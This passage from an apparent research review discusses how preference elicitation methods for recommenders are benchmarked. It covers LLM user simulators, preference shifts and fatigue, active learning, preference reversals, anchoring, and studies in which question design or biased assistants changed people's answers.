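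The researchers choose several simulators from different model families, preferably leaving out any family that a competing method uses. They write down in advance which methods they will compare and what result would count as agreement. If they use human conversations to improve the simulators, they validate them on data from other people, because a simulator may match only the people it was adjusted to match.

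They then test the same methods on a random sample of people, with the same question limits and test items. These methods should include some that did badly in simulation as well as the leaders. If participants try only the top three out of twenty, nobody will find out if the simulations wrongly eliminated the best one.

Researchers then compare the ranking of methods obtained with language models to the ranking obtained with people. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, works well for this. Four methods can be ordered in 24 ways, so a random ranking would match people's exactly about 4% of the time. A perfect match is therefore reasonable evidence with four methods but weak evidence with three, where it would happen by chance about 17% of the time.

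The human ranking is uncertain too. Suppose two methods truly differ by 2 percentage points, each is tested on a separate group of 36 people, and scores vary between people with a standard deviation of 12 points. The better method will score higher about 76% of the time. A simulator that always ranked the two correctly would disagree with the human result the other 24% of the time, so a disagreement about two close methods is weak evidence against a simulator. With 144 people per method, the correct simulator would disagree only about 8% of the time.

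To show this uncertainty, the researchers can repeatedly resample their participants, with replacement, and recalculate tau each time. The middle 95% of the results gives an approximate interval. The researchers should resample whole people, not single answers, and report tau for each simulator as well as the average. If the interval runs from −0.2 to 0.9, they tested too few people to know whether the simulator works.

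The size of each difference matters as well as the order. Suppose method A leads method B by 5 points among 1,000 simulated users. In a sample of 80 people who tried both methods, A leads by 1 point, but among simulated users built from those people's profiles, it leads by 4. The simulator overstates A's lead by 3 points in the sample, so a corrected estimate for the full set is 5 − 3 = 2 points. Most of the uncertainty in that estimate comes from the sample of 80 people. The correction is most useful when each simulated user's results closely follow those of the person it represents, because the errors then vary little from person to person.

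The researchers should also check whether their procedure can detect a deliberately biased simulator. They could instruct one simulator to give longer and clearer answers to method A's questions, then run the same comparison. If the biased simulator passes, the sample is too small or the measures don't capture the bias.

A simulator's passing result applies only to the subjects, methods and kinds of people in the sample. In the 2023 experiments, for example, the same model ranked methods well for news articles and badly for moral judgments. Where simulated and human rankings clearly disagree, the benchmark should use the human ranking.

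## How do methods perform when preferences change during questioning?

Most elicitation methods treat a person's preferences as fixed during questioning. *Provably Efficient Personalized Multi-Objective Bandits with Proactive Conversational Queries* (2026), for example, assumes that each user's preferences stay the same and leaves changing preferences to future work. This assumption probably does little harm when a method asks five questions in two minutes, but it matters more when questioning lasts hours or days, because the method may rely on answers the person would no longer give.

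### Why people change their answers

Suppose Pat picks a tennis article over a science article, then picks the science article when the same question comes up later. The change could be *random variation*, which is inconsistency with no lasting cause, such as a slip or a toss-up between two articles she likes equally. It could be *fatigue*, if she is tired and now reads only the headlines. It could come from *learning about the options*, if she discovered during the session that she enjoys long science articles. Or it could be a *preference shift*, a lasting change in what she wants, perhaps after she injured her elbow and gave up tennis.

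People can also learn about their own views during questioning. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) is an interview study about who should receive a donated kidney. When the interviewers asked for their reasons, two participants changed their minds about whether a patient's dependents matter.

How a method should handle changes in Pat's answers depends on the cause. If her answers vary at random, the method should use all of them. If she is tired, it should give less weight to her later answers, but if she has learned something or her preferences have shifted, it should give less weight to her earlier ones. A method that treats fatigue as a preference shift will discount the answers she gave before she was tired, which are the most reliable.

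### Which repeated questions can separate the causes

To tell the causes apart, a researcher can ask some questions twice within a few minutes near the start of a session, do the same near the end, and ask them all again after a day's rest. Each cause should leave a different pattern:

| | Repeats a few minutes apart | Early answers against late ones | After a day's rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Agree equally often all session | Agree as often as close repeats | Nothing changes |
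| Fatigue | Agree less often late in the session | Agree less often than early repeats | Consistency returns |
| Learning about the options | Agree more often late in the session | Agree less often than late repeats | Later answers persist |
| Preference shift | Agree often before and after the shift | Agree less often than close repeats | Later answers persist |

Fatigue and learning can both look like a change in preferences. A tired person may start applying one simple rule consistently, which looks like a preference shift until they rest. Someone who learns something decisive from a single article may look the same as someone whose tastes have changed.

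We can use the difference between close and distant repeats to estimate how many preferences have reversed. Suppose repeats a few minutes apart agree 82% of the time, and repeats a week apart agree 69% of the time. If a share s of the preferences reversed during the week and people slip equally often on both occasions, then

0.82(1 − s) + 0.18s = 0.69

so s is about 0.2. The calculation assumes that no preferences change within a few minutes. *Testing the Generalizability of the Priority Heuristic to Two-Stage Decision Making Tasks* makes the same assumption in its "true and error" model, which treats each choice as either a true preference or a mistake.

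Preferences can drift even within one session. *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making* (Zylberberg, Bakkour and colleagues, 2024) reanalyzed an experiment in which 30 people each made 210 choices between snacks, including 60 pairs shown twice. People were more likely to make the same choice both times when the pair's two appearances were closer together. Independent random errors would not produce this pattern, though people may also have remembered and repeated their recent answers.

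Researchers can separate fatigue from learning by checking whether answers become less consistent, as fatigue would make them, or more consistent, as learning would. *Valuing informal carers' quality of life using best-worst scaling* gave people the same sequence of four tasks twice and compared their consistency in the two halves.

Long questionnaires don't always tire people. In *Testing a discrete choice experiment including duration to value health states*, answers became more erratic towards the end, which the researchers attributed to fatigue. But *How Much Credence Does It Take?*, a Swedish study that gave each beef buyer 22 choices, cites an analysis by Hess, Hensher and Daly that found no fatigue effects in five earlier studies.

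When a study doesn't repeat questions, even a clear trend in the answers can be hard to explain. In *Balancing the rota*, nurses chose between shift patterns in 12 tasks. Their dislike of losing whole weekends grew over the session, while their views on night work and pay stayed fairly stable. The researchers could not tell whether the nurses were forming clearer preferences, getting tired or answering strategically.

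### How often people reverse decisions about kidneys

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two imaginary patients should receive a kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Each session had 60 comparisons, six of which appeared in every session. The researchers varied the order of the patients and their features to make the repeats harder to recognize.

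The larger of the two studies analyzed answers from 52 people, who saw each repeated comparison twice per session. They departed from their own usual answer at most 1% of the time on three comparisons where nearly everyone agreed, and 12% to 14% of the time on three that divided participants. Only 5 of the 52 people were perfectly consistent. The paper's summary gives 10% to 18% across both studies, although its averages for the comparisons that divided people range only from 10% to 14%.

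These figures show how often people depart from their usual answer, so two answers to the same question disagree more often than these figures suggest. If each answer has an independent 14% chance of differing from the usual answer, two answers disagree 2 × 0.14 × 0.86, or about 24%, of the time.

Carelessness probably wasn't the main cause. Participants in the larger study had to confirm each choice, and they went back to change it less than 2% of the time. On the comparisons that divided people, unusual answers took a median of 8 seconds, compared with 6 for usual ones. People were also less consistent when their estimated weights gave the two patients similar scores. The logistic choice rule predicts this even if preferences never change. This inconsistency is still a problem for elicitation, because close comparisons reveal the most about a person's exact weights.

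Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Models of the same person from different sessions agreed on 80% of pairs, while models of different people agreed on 73%. Models of a program that always followed the same rules agreed on only 89%, because 60 answers don't fully determine the rules.

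The researchers take the 9-point gap between people and the program as evidence that people changed how they made decisions. But the program never made a mistake, and random mistakes would also have caused people's models to differ. A program with fixed preferences and a human error rate would have been a better comparison.

*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study, gives somewhat better evidence that preferences change. It analyzed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Participants changed 6% to 20% of their answers to six repeated comparisons. Models fitted to different sessions agreed less when the sessions were further apart. Random mistakes alone wouldn't explain this trend, but it was weak (correlation −0.12). The study repeated questions both within and between sessions, which is necessary to separate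 random variation from a shift in preferences, but its main measure of consistency combines the two.

Some people seemed to simplify their decisions. Among the 147 people whose answers and models were both relatively stable, the models relied on fewer patient features as the sessions went on. The researchers suggest they were either mentally tired or settling on a clearer view. Tiredness within a session doesn't seem to fully explain the change, because they had days to recover between sessions, but they may have grown bored with the study.

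Another 153 people had relatively unstable answers and models. A neural network trained on each person's own answers had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for this group than for the stable one. When the researchers trained models on one session and tested them on later ones, errors for this group increased with the number of questions since training for three of the four starting sessions. Some of that increase is expected because the researchers selected people whose models changed between sessions. More than two-thirds of the 1,410 original participants dropped out or failed attention checks, and those who remained may not be typical.

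### Active learning after a preference shift

In human studies, nobody knows exactly when or how a preference changed. Keswani and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by programming the change into simulated people. Each simulated person compared up to 50 pairs of generic cases, always choosing the case with the higher weighted sum of numerical features. The weights were random numbers between −1 and 1, and they changed once, after about 10, 20 or 30 comparisons.

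| Kind of change | What happens to the weights |
|---|---|
| Simplify to the main feature | Only the feature with the largest weight still counts |
| Simplify to a random feature | Only one feature, picked at random, still counts |
| Complicate | The person goes from using one feature to using all of them |
| Replace | The person gets new random weights, unrelated to the old ones |

The researchers compared random questions with two kinds of active learning, in which each question depends on the answers so far. One active policy asks about the pair that its current estimate puts closest to a tie. The other is Bayesian and, like OPEN, asks the question expected to reduce uncertainty the most. All three policies used the same predictor, fitted to every answer so far, so any difference in accuracy came from the questions. The researchers measured accuracy on 1,000 held-out comparisons and averaged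 it over 50 simulated people.

Both active policies beat random questions before the change. Afterwards, the results depended on the number of features, the timing and the kind of change:

| Features | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Simplify to the main feature after 10 answers | Bayesian policy overtakes random questions within 10 more answers; closest-call policy takes longer |
| 5 | Replace | Bayesian policy overtakes random questions within 20 more answers |
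| 10 | Simplify to the main feature after 20 or 30 answers | Both active policies stay level with random questions or below them |
| 10 | Replace | Both active policies are level with random questions or below them |

Smaller changes reduced performance much less. When people simplified their preferences to their four most important features instead of one, both active policies recovered well and beat random questions in every setting. With two features left, the policies' advantage was smaller.

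Active learning can recover slowly because it chooses each question using answers that no longer hold. Suppose Pat's weights are 0.7 for science and 0.3 for tennis, and then they swap. The closest-call policy still uses the old estimate, so it offers her an article with 3 units of science or one with 7 units of tennis. Both were worth 2.1 under the old weights, but they are now worth 0.9 and 4.9, so Pat easily picks tennis. Her answer shows only that her weight on science is below 0.7. A random question might have offered 5 units of each and shown that the weight was below 0.5.

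The predictor also counts old answers as much as new ones, so its estimate moves slowly and the next question may again be close to the old tie. With ten features, it has more weights to relearn. If the change comes after 30 answers, old answers still outnumber new ones at the end of the test. Keswani and colleagues expect active learning to recover eventually, but not within 50 questions in these cases. This is a serious weakness because active learning is meant to save questions.

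They also simulated random variation without any lasting change. When they added noise to the comparison of the two cases' totals, the Bayesian policy still beat random questions, even at high noise levels. When they instead redrew the weights around a fixed average before every answer, active learning had almost no advantage. An error rate alone therefore isn't enough to tell which policy will do better.

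The simulated people changed their preferences suddenly and only once, and they made no mistakes except in the noise tests. The predictor had no way to discount old answers. The results are good evidence against using active learning without allowing for change, but they don't show that active learning can't work when preferences change.

### How much should a method forget?

Keswani and colleagues suggest ignoring some early answers or counting older ones less. This makes the estimate less precise if preferences haven't changed. Suppose each answer gives a noisy estimate of Pat's weight on science, which is 0.7 for the first ten answers and 0.3 for the next ten. Averaging all twenty gives about 0.5, which is wrong for both periods. Averaging only the last ten gives about 0.3, her current weight. But if her weight had never changed, using only ten answers would have increased the standard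 error by about 41% (a factor of √2).

A compromise is to let each answer count 0.9 times as much as the one after it:

| Answers used | Average estimate after the shift (true weight 0.3) | Increase in standard error if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| All twenty, equally | 0.50 | None |
| All twenty, older ones count less | 0.40 | 16% |
| Last ten only | 0.30 | 41% |

Whether to drop the older half of the answers depends on the size of the shift. If single answers have a standard deviation of 0.3, using all twenty gives a lower average squared error than using only the latest ten whenever the weight moves by less than about 0.13. For shifts that small, dropping the older answers adds more error through noise than it removes.

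A method could also test for a shift before discarding any answers. In this example, the averages of the first and last ten answers differ by 0.4, about three times the standard error of the difference, so a shift would be fairly easy to detect. However, repeating the test after every answer would raise more false alarms. If Pat was just tired, discarding her early answers would leave only her least reliable ones.

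Language models that predict from a transcript don't give each answer an explicit weight, so the weight of old answers can't be directly reduced. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026), a survey of systems that learn from a record of past behavior in their input, warns that behavior that was ideal before a change in goals can become misleading afterwards. A transcript that includes Pat's early enthusiasm for tennis could mislead a language model in the same way. Researchers could test this by removing the old answers and checking whether the predictions improve.

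### People who are still learning what they like

*The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studied how to help someone who discovers their preferences by trying things. In its simulations, each of four options had a fixed but unknown probability of pleasing the person. In each of 50 rounds, the person requested an option, the assistant decided which one they got, and the person found out whether they liked it. The assistant saw the requests but never learned whether the person was pleased.

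The assistant may mistake experimentation for preference. Suppose Pat tries a tennis article first, enjoys it and keeps asking for more. An assistant that assumes Pat already knows her tastes may give her only tennis articles, and neither she nor the assistant will learn that she would have liked science more.

The researchers trained assistants for people who followed different learning rules, and another for someone who already knew their preferences but sometimes made mistakes. The table gives the change in the average number of pleasing outcomes over 50 rounds, compared with no help:

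| How the person learns | Assistant trained for this rule | Assistant that assumes known preferences |
|---|---|---|
| Usually requests the option with the best record so far | +2.1 | −4.0 |
| Repeats an option after a success, switches after a failure | +3.8 | −2.0 |
| Requests each option in proportion to its chance of being best | +0.6 | −0.2 |
| Favors options that look good or remain uncertain | +2.4 | +1.3 |
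| Follows a nearly optimal plan | −0.7 | −1.5 |

In four of the five cases, assuming that people already knew their preferences was worse than giving no help. In a separate test, the researchers estimated the options' probabilities from a person's first five requests. When they made the same assumption, their estimates for three of the five learning rules were worse than before they saw any requests.

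The people who learned best on their own weren't always the easiest to help. Switching options after every failure works poorly for someone without help, but it lets the assistant tell exactly how each round went. With help, people who followed this rule did almost as well as the best unassisted learners.

Assuming the wrong learning rule could also do harm, and no real people took part, so we don't know which rule describes them best. But the study shows that benchmarks can't test whether a method misreads experimentation if their simulated users know all their preferences from the start. It also suggests letting people sample the options first. In a version where the assistant could either act or let the person choose, the trained assistant first showed the person different options, then watched their choices, and then acted on what it had learned.

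### Measuring robustness to change

A benchmark can use three measures to show how well a method copes with change.

*Accuracy on current preferences* is accuracy on held-out choices made after the shift. An average over the whole session can hide a failure after the shift, since a method that scores 85% before it and 55% after it still averages 70%.

*Answers needed to recover* is the number of answers after the shift that the method needs to reach a chosen accuracy. A better target than the method's accuracy before the shift is the accuracy of the same method restarted at the moment of the shift. The earlier accuracy can mislead because a person who has simplified their preferences may be easier to predict. If the restarted version does better, using the old answers lowers accuracy overall.

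*Loss when no shift occurs* is the accuracy a method loses by allowing for preference changes when there are none. Researchers measure it by comparing the method's accuracy with and without forgetting on people whose preferences stay the same.

For example, suppose two versions of a method each ask 20 questions, and some people's preferences shift after the tenth:

| | Keeps all answers | Keeps the last ten |
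|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on current preferences after a shift | 65% | 77% |
| Answers needed to recover to 75% | More than 10 | 9 |
| Accuracy when no shift occurs | 80% | 77% |
| Loss when no shift occurs | 0 points | 3 points |

Forgetting raises accuracy by 12 points for people whose preferences shift and lowers it by 3 points for everyone else, so it raises average accuracy only if preferences shift for more than one person in five. A benchmark in which every simulated user's preferences shift would exaggerate its value.

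With real people, researchers can question participants over several sessions, freeze the predictor after each one, and test it on choices from the next. Every session should include near-identical questions to estimate the noise ceiling, the best score possible given how inconsistently people answer, because fatigue can lower that ceiling even when preferences stay the same. To measure how well a method recovers from a change that starts at a known point, researchers could ask participants to choose articles for themselves and then, partway through, for a friend with different interests. This switch would be more abrupt than most real changes, but researchers would know which answers no longer applied.

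## Does questioning reveal preferences or shape them?

Pat's answers can change during a session because she is tired or has learned something. The questions can also affect what she says she wants, and sometimes what she does afterwards. How much this matters for a benchmark depends on what we think a preference is before anyone asks about it.

### Settled, discovered or constructed

Economists have traditionally assumed that people have *settled preferences*, which Pommeranz and colleagues describe as stable, consistent, and known to the people who hold them. If so, Pat's answers and her held-out choices both reflect her preferences with some error. A benchmark can then test against any sensible kind of choice, because the errors average out as the number of choices grows.

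The economist Charles Plott proposed in *Rational Individual Behavior in Markets and Social Choice Processes* (1996) that people have *discovered preferences*. As Sugden (2024) summarizes the argument in *Daniel Kahneman and the concept of the true self*, everyone has coherent preferences, but biases can hide them in unfamiliar tasks. On this account, people with enough experience and a good enough reason to care arrive at choices that reflect their stable preferences. If Plott is right, a benchmark should test predictions against the choices people make after they have tried the options and seen the results, because a method that mispredicts someone's first choice may still correctly predict what they would choose later.

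The psychologist Paul Slovic argues that people often form their preferences while answering, and calls these *constructed preferences*. *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995) bases this on experiments in which supposedly equivalent ways of asking led to systematically different answers. Simon et al. (2008) credit Payne, Bettman and Schkade (1999), among others, with comparing the process to architecture rather than archaeology. On this view, a held-out choice is also constructed, so a benchmark can measure how well a method predicts answers to that kind of question in that setting. A different kind of question might favor a different method, and averaging over more choices wouldn't show which method was right.

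Slovic's claim is about many preferences, not all of them. Someone with a peanut allergy will turn down peanuts however we ask.

### When choosing and pricing disagree

If preferences are settled, two fair ways of asking should put the options in the same order, apart from errors. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1971) tested this with pairs of bets. In one pair, the safe bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1. The risky bet had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. Both bets were worth about $3.95 on average.

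In the first experiment, 173 students chose the bet they would rather play from each pair. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets one at a time and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. They chose the safe bet about half the time, but in 83% of those cases they later priced the risky bet higher. When they chose the risky bet, they priced the safe one higher only 6% of the time. They felt as strongly about the choices they later contradicted as about the others, so indifference doesn't explain the result.

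In a second experiment, participants stated the highest price they would pay instead of the lowest they would accept. In a third, participants played the bets on a roulette wheel and kept their winnings.

| | Imaginary bets, selling prices | Imaginary bets, buying prices | Real bets, selling prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 173 | 66 | 14 |
| Chose the safe bet, priced the risky one higher | 42.5% | 27.1% | 32.1% |
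| Chose the risky bet, priced the safe one higher | 3.1% | 12.7% | 4.8% |
| Choice and prices agreed | 54.4% | 60.2% | 63.1% |

If someone had used each person's prices for the bets to predict that they would choose the one they priced higher, between 54% and 63% of the predictions would have been correct, compared with 50% for a coin flip.

Lichtenstein and Slovic also checked whether errors alone could produce these figures. Let p be the probability that someone truly prefers the safe bet, and suppose people slip at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. Let a be the share of cases in which both answers favor the safe bet, and d the share in which both favor the risky one. Let b and c be the shares of the two kinds of reversal. Then

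p(1 − p) = (ad − bc) / ((a + d) − (b + c))

The left side is at most 0.25, which it reaches when p is one half. The right side is about 0.29 in the first experiment and above 0.25 in the other two. No combination of error rates fits the data, so this simple version of the settled view fails.

The researchers think that people who name a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downward, but don't adjust far enough for a bet they will probably lose. People choosing between two bets have no such starting point. The second experiment, which used 49 pairs of bets, supports this explanation. The number of people who priced the risky bet higher rose with the gap between its prize and the safe bet's (correlation 0.55), but the number who chose the risky bet did not (−0.03).

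Lichtenstein and Slovic's follow-up, *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, found the same reversals among visitors to a Las Vegas casino, so the effect isn't limited to students.

### Choice, matching and arbitrary prices

Pricing isn't the only question format whose results conflict with people's choices. Tversky, Sattath and Slovic (1988), in *Contingent Weighting in Judgment and Choice*, described two road safety programs. One would reduce annual deaths to 500 at a cost of $55 million, and the other would reduce them to 570 at a cost of $12 million. When asked to choose, 67% of people picked the program that saved more lives.

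Other participants did a *matching* task. They saw the same table with one number missing and filled in the value that would make the programs equally attractive. Someone who answered that the first program would have to cost $40 million, for example, should prefer the second when the first is at its real cost of $55 million. Only 4% gave answers implying a preference for the program that saved more lives.

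The first program costs $43 million more and saves 70 more people, or about $614,000 per life. Most people's choices implied that a life was worth more than that, but nearly everyone's matching answers implied that it was worth less. The researchers suggest that people give extra weight to the most important attribute when they choose. Pommeranz and colleagues cite three later studies by Fischer and colleagues (1999) that confirmed this pattern.

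In "Coherent Arbitrariness", Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003) tested whether an irrelevant number could change how much people would pay for a product, an effect called anchoring. They showed 55 students six products, including a cordless keyboard and wine. The students wrote the last two digits of their social security number as a price, said whether they would pay it for each product, and then stated the most they would pay. Their answers could commit them to a real purchase, though not necessarily at their maximum price. For the keyboard, the average maximum was about $56 among the fifth of students with the highest digits and about $16 among the fifth with the lowest.

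Despite this, nearly everyone offered more for the keyboard than for a trackball and more for the better of two wines. The number changed how much they would pay but not which product they valued more.

Anchoring is a problem for anyone who uses consistency to check an elicitation method. Suppose a news service starts by asking Pat whether she would pay $40 a month, and she then gives high but orderly prices for ten different packages. A predictor fitted to seven of those prices would predict the other three well. If the service had started with $10, her prices might have been much lower but just as predictable. A held-out test from the same session can't detect the anchor, because it affects both the training and test answers.

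The size of this effect is disputed. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, 2012) repeated the procedure and found only very weak anchoring with ordinary goods and none with lotteries. The keyboard result is therefore a reason to test for anchoring, but not a good estimate of its size.

### Do practice and real stakes remove these effects?

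Defenders of discovered preferences can reply that most of these experiments asked people to do an unfamiliar task, such as setting a selling price for a bet, only once and with little to gain from doing it well.

The real-money experiment from 1971 partly answers this. The 14 participants made each choice and named each price three times. Before the last round, the experimenter reminded them of their earlier answers and asked for a final decision. The rules also made honest pricing the best strategy. Among people who chose the safe bet, the reversal rate was 56%, compared with 83% in the first experiment, but 11 of the 14 participants still reversed at least once. Grether and Plott (1979), who were skeptical of the original results, also found that reversals survived real payments.

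Lichtenstein and Slovic then interviewed 11 participants and tried to talk them out of their reversals. Six changed an answer after a little persuasion. Three changed only after the experimenter explained how he could use their answers to take points from them indefinitely. He would sell them the risky bet at their own high price, swap it for the safe bet they said they preferred, buy that back at their lower price, and start again. The other two insisted that their answers reflected how they felt about the bets.

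Nine of the eleven people changed their answers as the experimenter pressed them harder and harder to be consistent. We can't tell how many had learned something about what they wanted and how many just wanted the interview to end.

Later evidence on practice is mixed. Ferreira and Gravel, in *Revealing preference discovery*, cite several experiments in which choices became more consistent with standard theory as people gained experience. Sugden recalls that in experiments he ran with colleagues, violations of the theory often persisted through repeated practice with real incentives. Both cite the same 2001 study by Cubitt, Starmer and Sugden. The findings may be compatible, since an effect can shrink with practice without going away.

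People may also stop practising before they have discovered all their preferences. *Preference discovery* (2025) reports an online experiment in which researchers assigned each participant preferences over fictitious goods and let them learn these by trying the goods. Participants reversed their choices mainly in the early rounds and eventually learned most, but not all, of their preferences. Trying something new was costly, and they did it less over time. Because the researchers assigned the preferences in advance, the experiment doesn't show that people discover their real tastes this way. But it does show that even if Plott is right, a benchmark can't assume experienced users know everything they would like.

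### Questions that change what people do

Questions can affect behavior as well as other answers. Morwitz, Johnson and Schmittlein (1993), in *Does Measuring Intent Change Behavior?*, used data on more than 40,000 households, some of which had answered a survey question about whether they intended to buy a car. The households that had answered were over a third more likely than the others to buy one in the following months. But repeated asking made people with little intention of buying less likely to buy.

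Later reviews find a smaller effect on average. *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior* (Wood et al., 2016) combined 116 tests and estimated an effect of 0.24 standard deviations. *The Question-Behavior Effect* (Rodrigues et al., 2015) looked only at randomized trials on health behavior and found 0.09. If half of people would do something anyway, these effects would raise that share by roughly 10 and 4 percentage points, respectively.

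Even a 4-point effect from questioning can distort a comparison of elicitation methods. Suppose one method asks Pat whether she plans to read more about tennis, predicts that she will read every tennis article, and scores well on what she reads the next week. The question itself may have caused some of that reading and so raised the method's score. Real behavior is usually a better test than hypothetical answers, but earlier questions can still influence it. Detecting this effect requires a comparison group that wasn't asked those questions.

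A conversational system can influence people in more ways than a survey can. Zheng and colleagues found that clarifying questions affected how carefully people checked a recommendation. Suggestions can also change opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch and colleagues had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. Those who wrote with an assistant that favored one side, based on the now outdated GPT-3, leaned towards that side both in their posts and in a survey afterwards. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), Fisher and colleagues found that people who talked to a politically biased chatbot tended to move towards its position, including people from the opposing party.

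The researchers in both studies deliberately biased their assistants, so the results don't show that neutral questions have the same effect. But an elicitation method's questions may not be neutral. A language model that asks Pat whether she enjoys science "because of its rigor" offers her a reason she might not have thought of.

### Moving answers towards the learner's assumptions

A learner has to assume a rule that connects people's preferences to their answers. If the rule is wrong, researchers usually look for a better one. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) instead changed how people answered so that their answers would fit the rule.

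Participants learned a simple driving game. Players lose a point or two for each move and 50 for hitting a sheep, and they gain one point for a coin and 50 for reaching the destination. Participants then compared pairs of short paths, mostly three moves long. A learning algorithm could use their choices to infer the value of coins, sheep and so on.

The learner might assume that people prefer the path with the higher *score so far*, or the one with the higher *best possible final score*, which is the score so far plus the most points the driver could still earn. The paper calls the second rule the regret model because it measures how far a path falls short of the best one. Suppose one path picks up a coin but ends eight moves from the destination, and another skips the coin and ends four moves away. The first path is one point ahead so far, but the second needs four fewer moves to finish,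 so its best possible final score is three points higher.

The researchers tried three ways of moving people towards each rule. In the first, they displayed the relevant numbers beside the paths without telling people to use them. In the second, they trained people to calculate the numbers and choose by them, with feedback on practice questions. In the third, they changed only the wording, from "Which path do you prefer?" to a question about which path had better immediate outcomes or reflected better decision-making. They also tested whether training in the driving game carried over to a space game with different scoring.

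The table gives the share of choices that each rule predicted correctly, first for a control group and then for the group the researchers tried to influence.

| | Score so far | Best possible final score |
|---|---|---|
| Displaying the numbers | 48.6% to 75.3% | 55.9% to 75.8% |
| Training | 53.7% to 75.5% | 68.8% to 75.4% |
| Training, then a different game | 60.0% to 86.3% | 72.9% to 72.6% |
| Rewording the question | 54.8% to 65.2% | 69.9% to 68.7% |

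Displaying the numbers and training people had large effects, particularly in getting them to judge paths by the score so far. The control groups already tended to judge paths by the best possible final score, which left less room to move people towards that rule. Participants also found the best possible final score harder to calculate, which may be why training them to use it didn't carry over to the space game.

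Wording had a weaker and less predictable effect. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, two new wordings changed accuracy from 67.8% to 69.4% for one rule and from 65.9% to 61.2% for another. Neither change was significant. However, a comparison of how probable the answers were under each rule showed that one wording significantly moved people towards a rule it wasn't meant to promote.

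Some of these figures are less solid than they look:

- The training and rewording experiments had only nine or ten people per group, and the significance tests treat their answers as independent. If answers from the same person have a correlation of 0.1, about 435 answers from nine people are worth only about 75 independent ones. The 10-point gain from rewording would then be about 1.3 standard errors, which isn't significant.
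- In the display experiment, the groups saw different mixes of questions. Pairs in which one path ended early made up 46% of the answers in the score-so-far group but only 21% in the control group. Those pairs may be easier to predict, because one path often reaches the destination, so part of the 27-point gain may come from the mix.
- The researchers excluded people who failed comprehension checks, and they did so unevenly. In the training experiment, they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on the best possible final score.

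The large effects of training are also less surprising given that the question changed. After training, people were asked which path had the highest score so far, or the "highest biggest possible final score", rather than which path they preferred. Answering correctly takes arithmetic, and the answer needn't reflect what the person wants.

### Did only the expression of preferences change?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues say that their methods change how people express their preferences, not the preferences themselves. They reasonably rule out one alternative, that the training just taught people the scoring better. That would have made the answers fit both rules better, but the groups generally moved most towards the rule the researchers had chosen for them.

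The participants' opinions also fit the researchers' claim. After the training experiment, people rated from 1 to 7 how often they agreed that the path with the higher number was better. The average was 6.3 for the best possible final score and 4.2 for the score so far. Many people in the score-so-far group seem to have applied a rule they didn't fully believe in, which suggests they had kept a view of their own.

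But this defense is awkward for anyone who wants to learn what people prefer. The score-so-far group's answers became easier to predict because some members gave answers further from what they thought.

The experiments can't show whether the claim holds for real tastes, because the researchers told participants what each coin was worth. Pat decides for herself what a science article is worth, and if a service spends twenty minutes training her to judge articles by topic, she may start to care more about topic. To find out, the researchers would have had to ask the neutral question again after the training, ideally on another day. If Slovic is right about constructed preferences, the distinction between revealing and shaping preferences is doubtful in many cases, since people may have no settled preference before the training.

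People may also change their answers because of what they think the answers are for. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite experiments by Treiman and colleagues (2024, 2025) in which people who believed they were training an AI system sometimes overrode their own judgment to teach it the behavior they thought it should have. If one elicitation method includes the notice "your answers will train our recommender" and another doesn't, Pat may therefore answer them differently, even if every question is the same.

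### Scoring well by making people easier to predict

In the driving game, the score-so-far rule predicted 22 percentage points more of people's choices after training. The rule was the same for both groups, used the game's true scoring, and was not fitted to anyone's answers, so all of the improvement came from training changing how people chose.

A benchmark would normally credit that improvement to the elicitation method. Suppose one news service asks Pat and other readers neutral questions, and another teaches them to judge articles by topic and ignore length. The results might be:

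| | Neutral questions | Questions that teach a rule |
|---|---|---|
| Test articles in the same session | 72% | 84% |
| Articles read the following week | 70% | 63% |

In the test session, Pat dutifully accepts a long article on AI because it is about science, but at breakfast on Tuesday she skips it because it is long. The second method scores 12 points higher in the test but 7 points lower in actual use.

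The noise ceiling doesn't reveal the problem. People who apply a simple rule answer repeated questions more consistently, so the ceiling rises along with the score, and the users just seem unusually reliable. A baseline from untrained people doesn't reveal it either, because trained people may be easier to predict even before the method uses any of their answers.

Even the learner doesn't always benefit from answers that are easier to predict. People trained on the score so far gave answers that fit the rule much better, but the scoring that the learner inferred from those answers often led to poor driving, partly because the questions included too few paths that reached the destination early. The driving improved when the researchers added 50 artificial answers about such paths. In most of the other comparisons, the influenced groups produced better driving than the control groups, so the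 approach can work when there is a true scoring to recover.

### Which answer should count?

Changing people's answers isn't always a fault. If Pat names a price for a subscription without noticing that it renews every month, showing her the yearly cost will change her answer, and she would probably be glad it did. It is hard to decide which changes are corrections like this one.

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman suggested letting people decide for themselves, in emails from 2015 that Sugden has published. He thought that people have preferences about the circumstances in which they answer a question, and that most would rather decide when they are calm, have time to think and can see the broader picture. He gave the example of people who arrive at a theater and find they have lost either their ticket or its price in cash. In an informal study, those who first considered the lost ticket often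 said they wouldn't buy another, then changed their minds after considering the lost cash. Those who considered the cash first said they would buy a ticket, and gave the same answer for the lost ticket. Kahneman took this to mean that people see the question about cash as a better guide to what they want.

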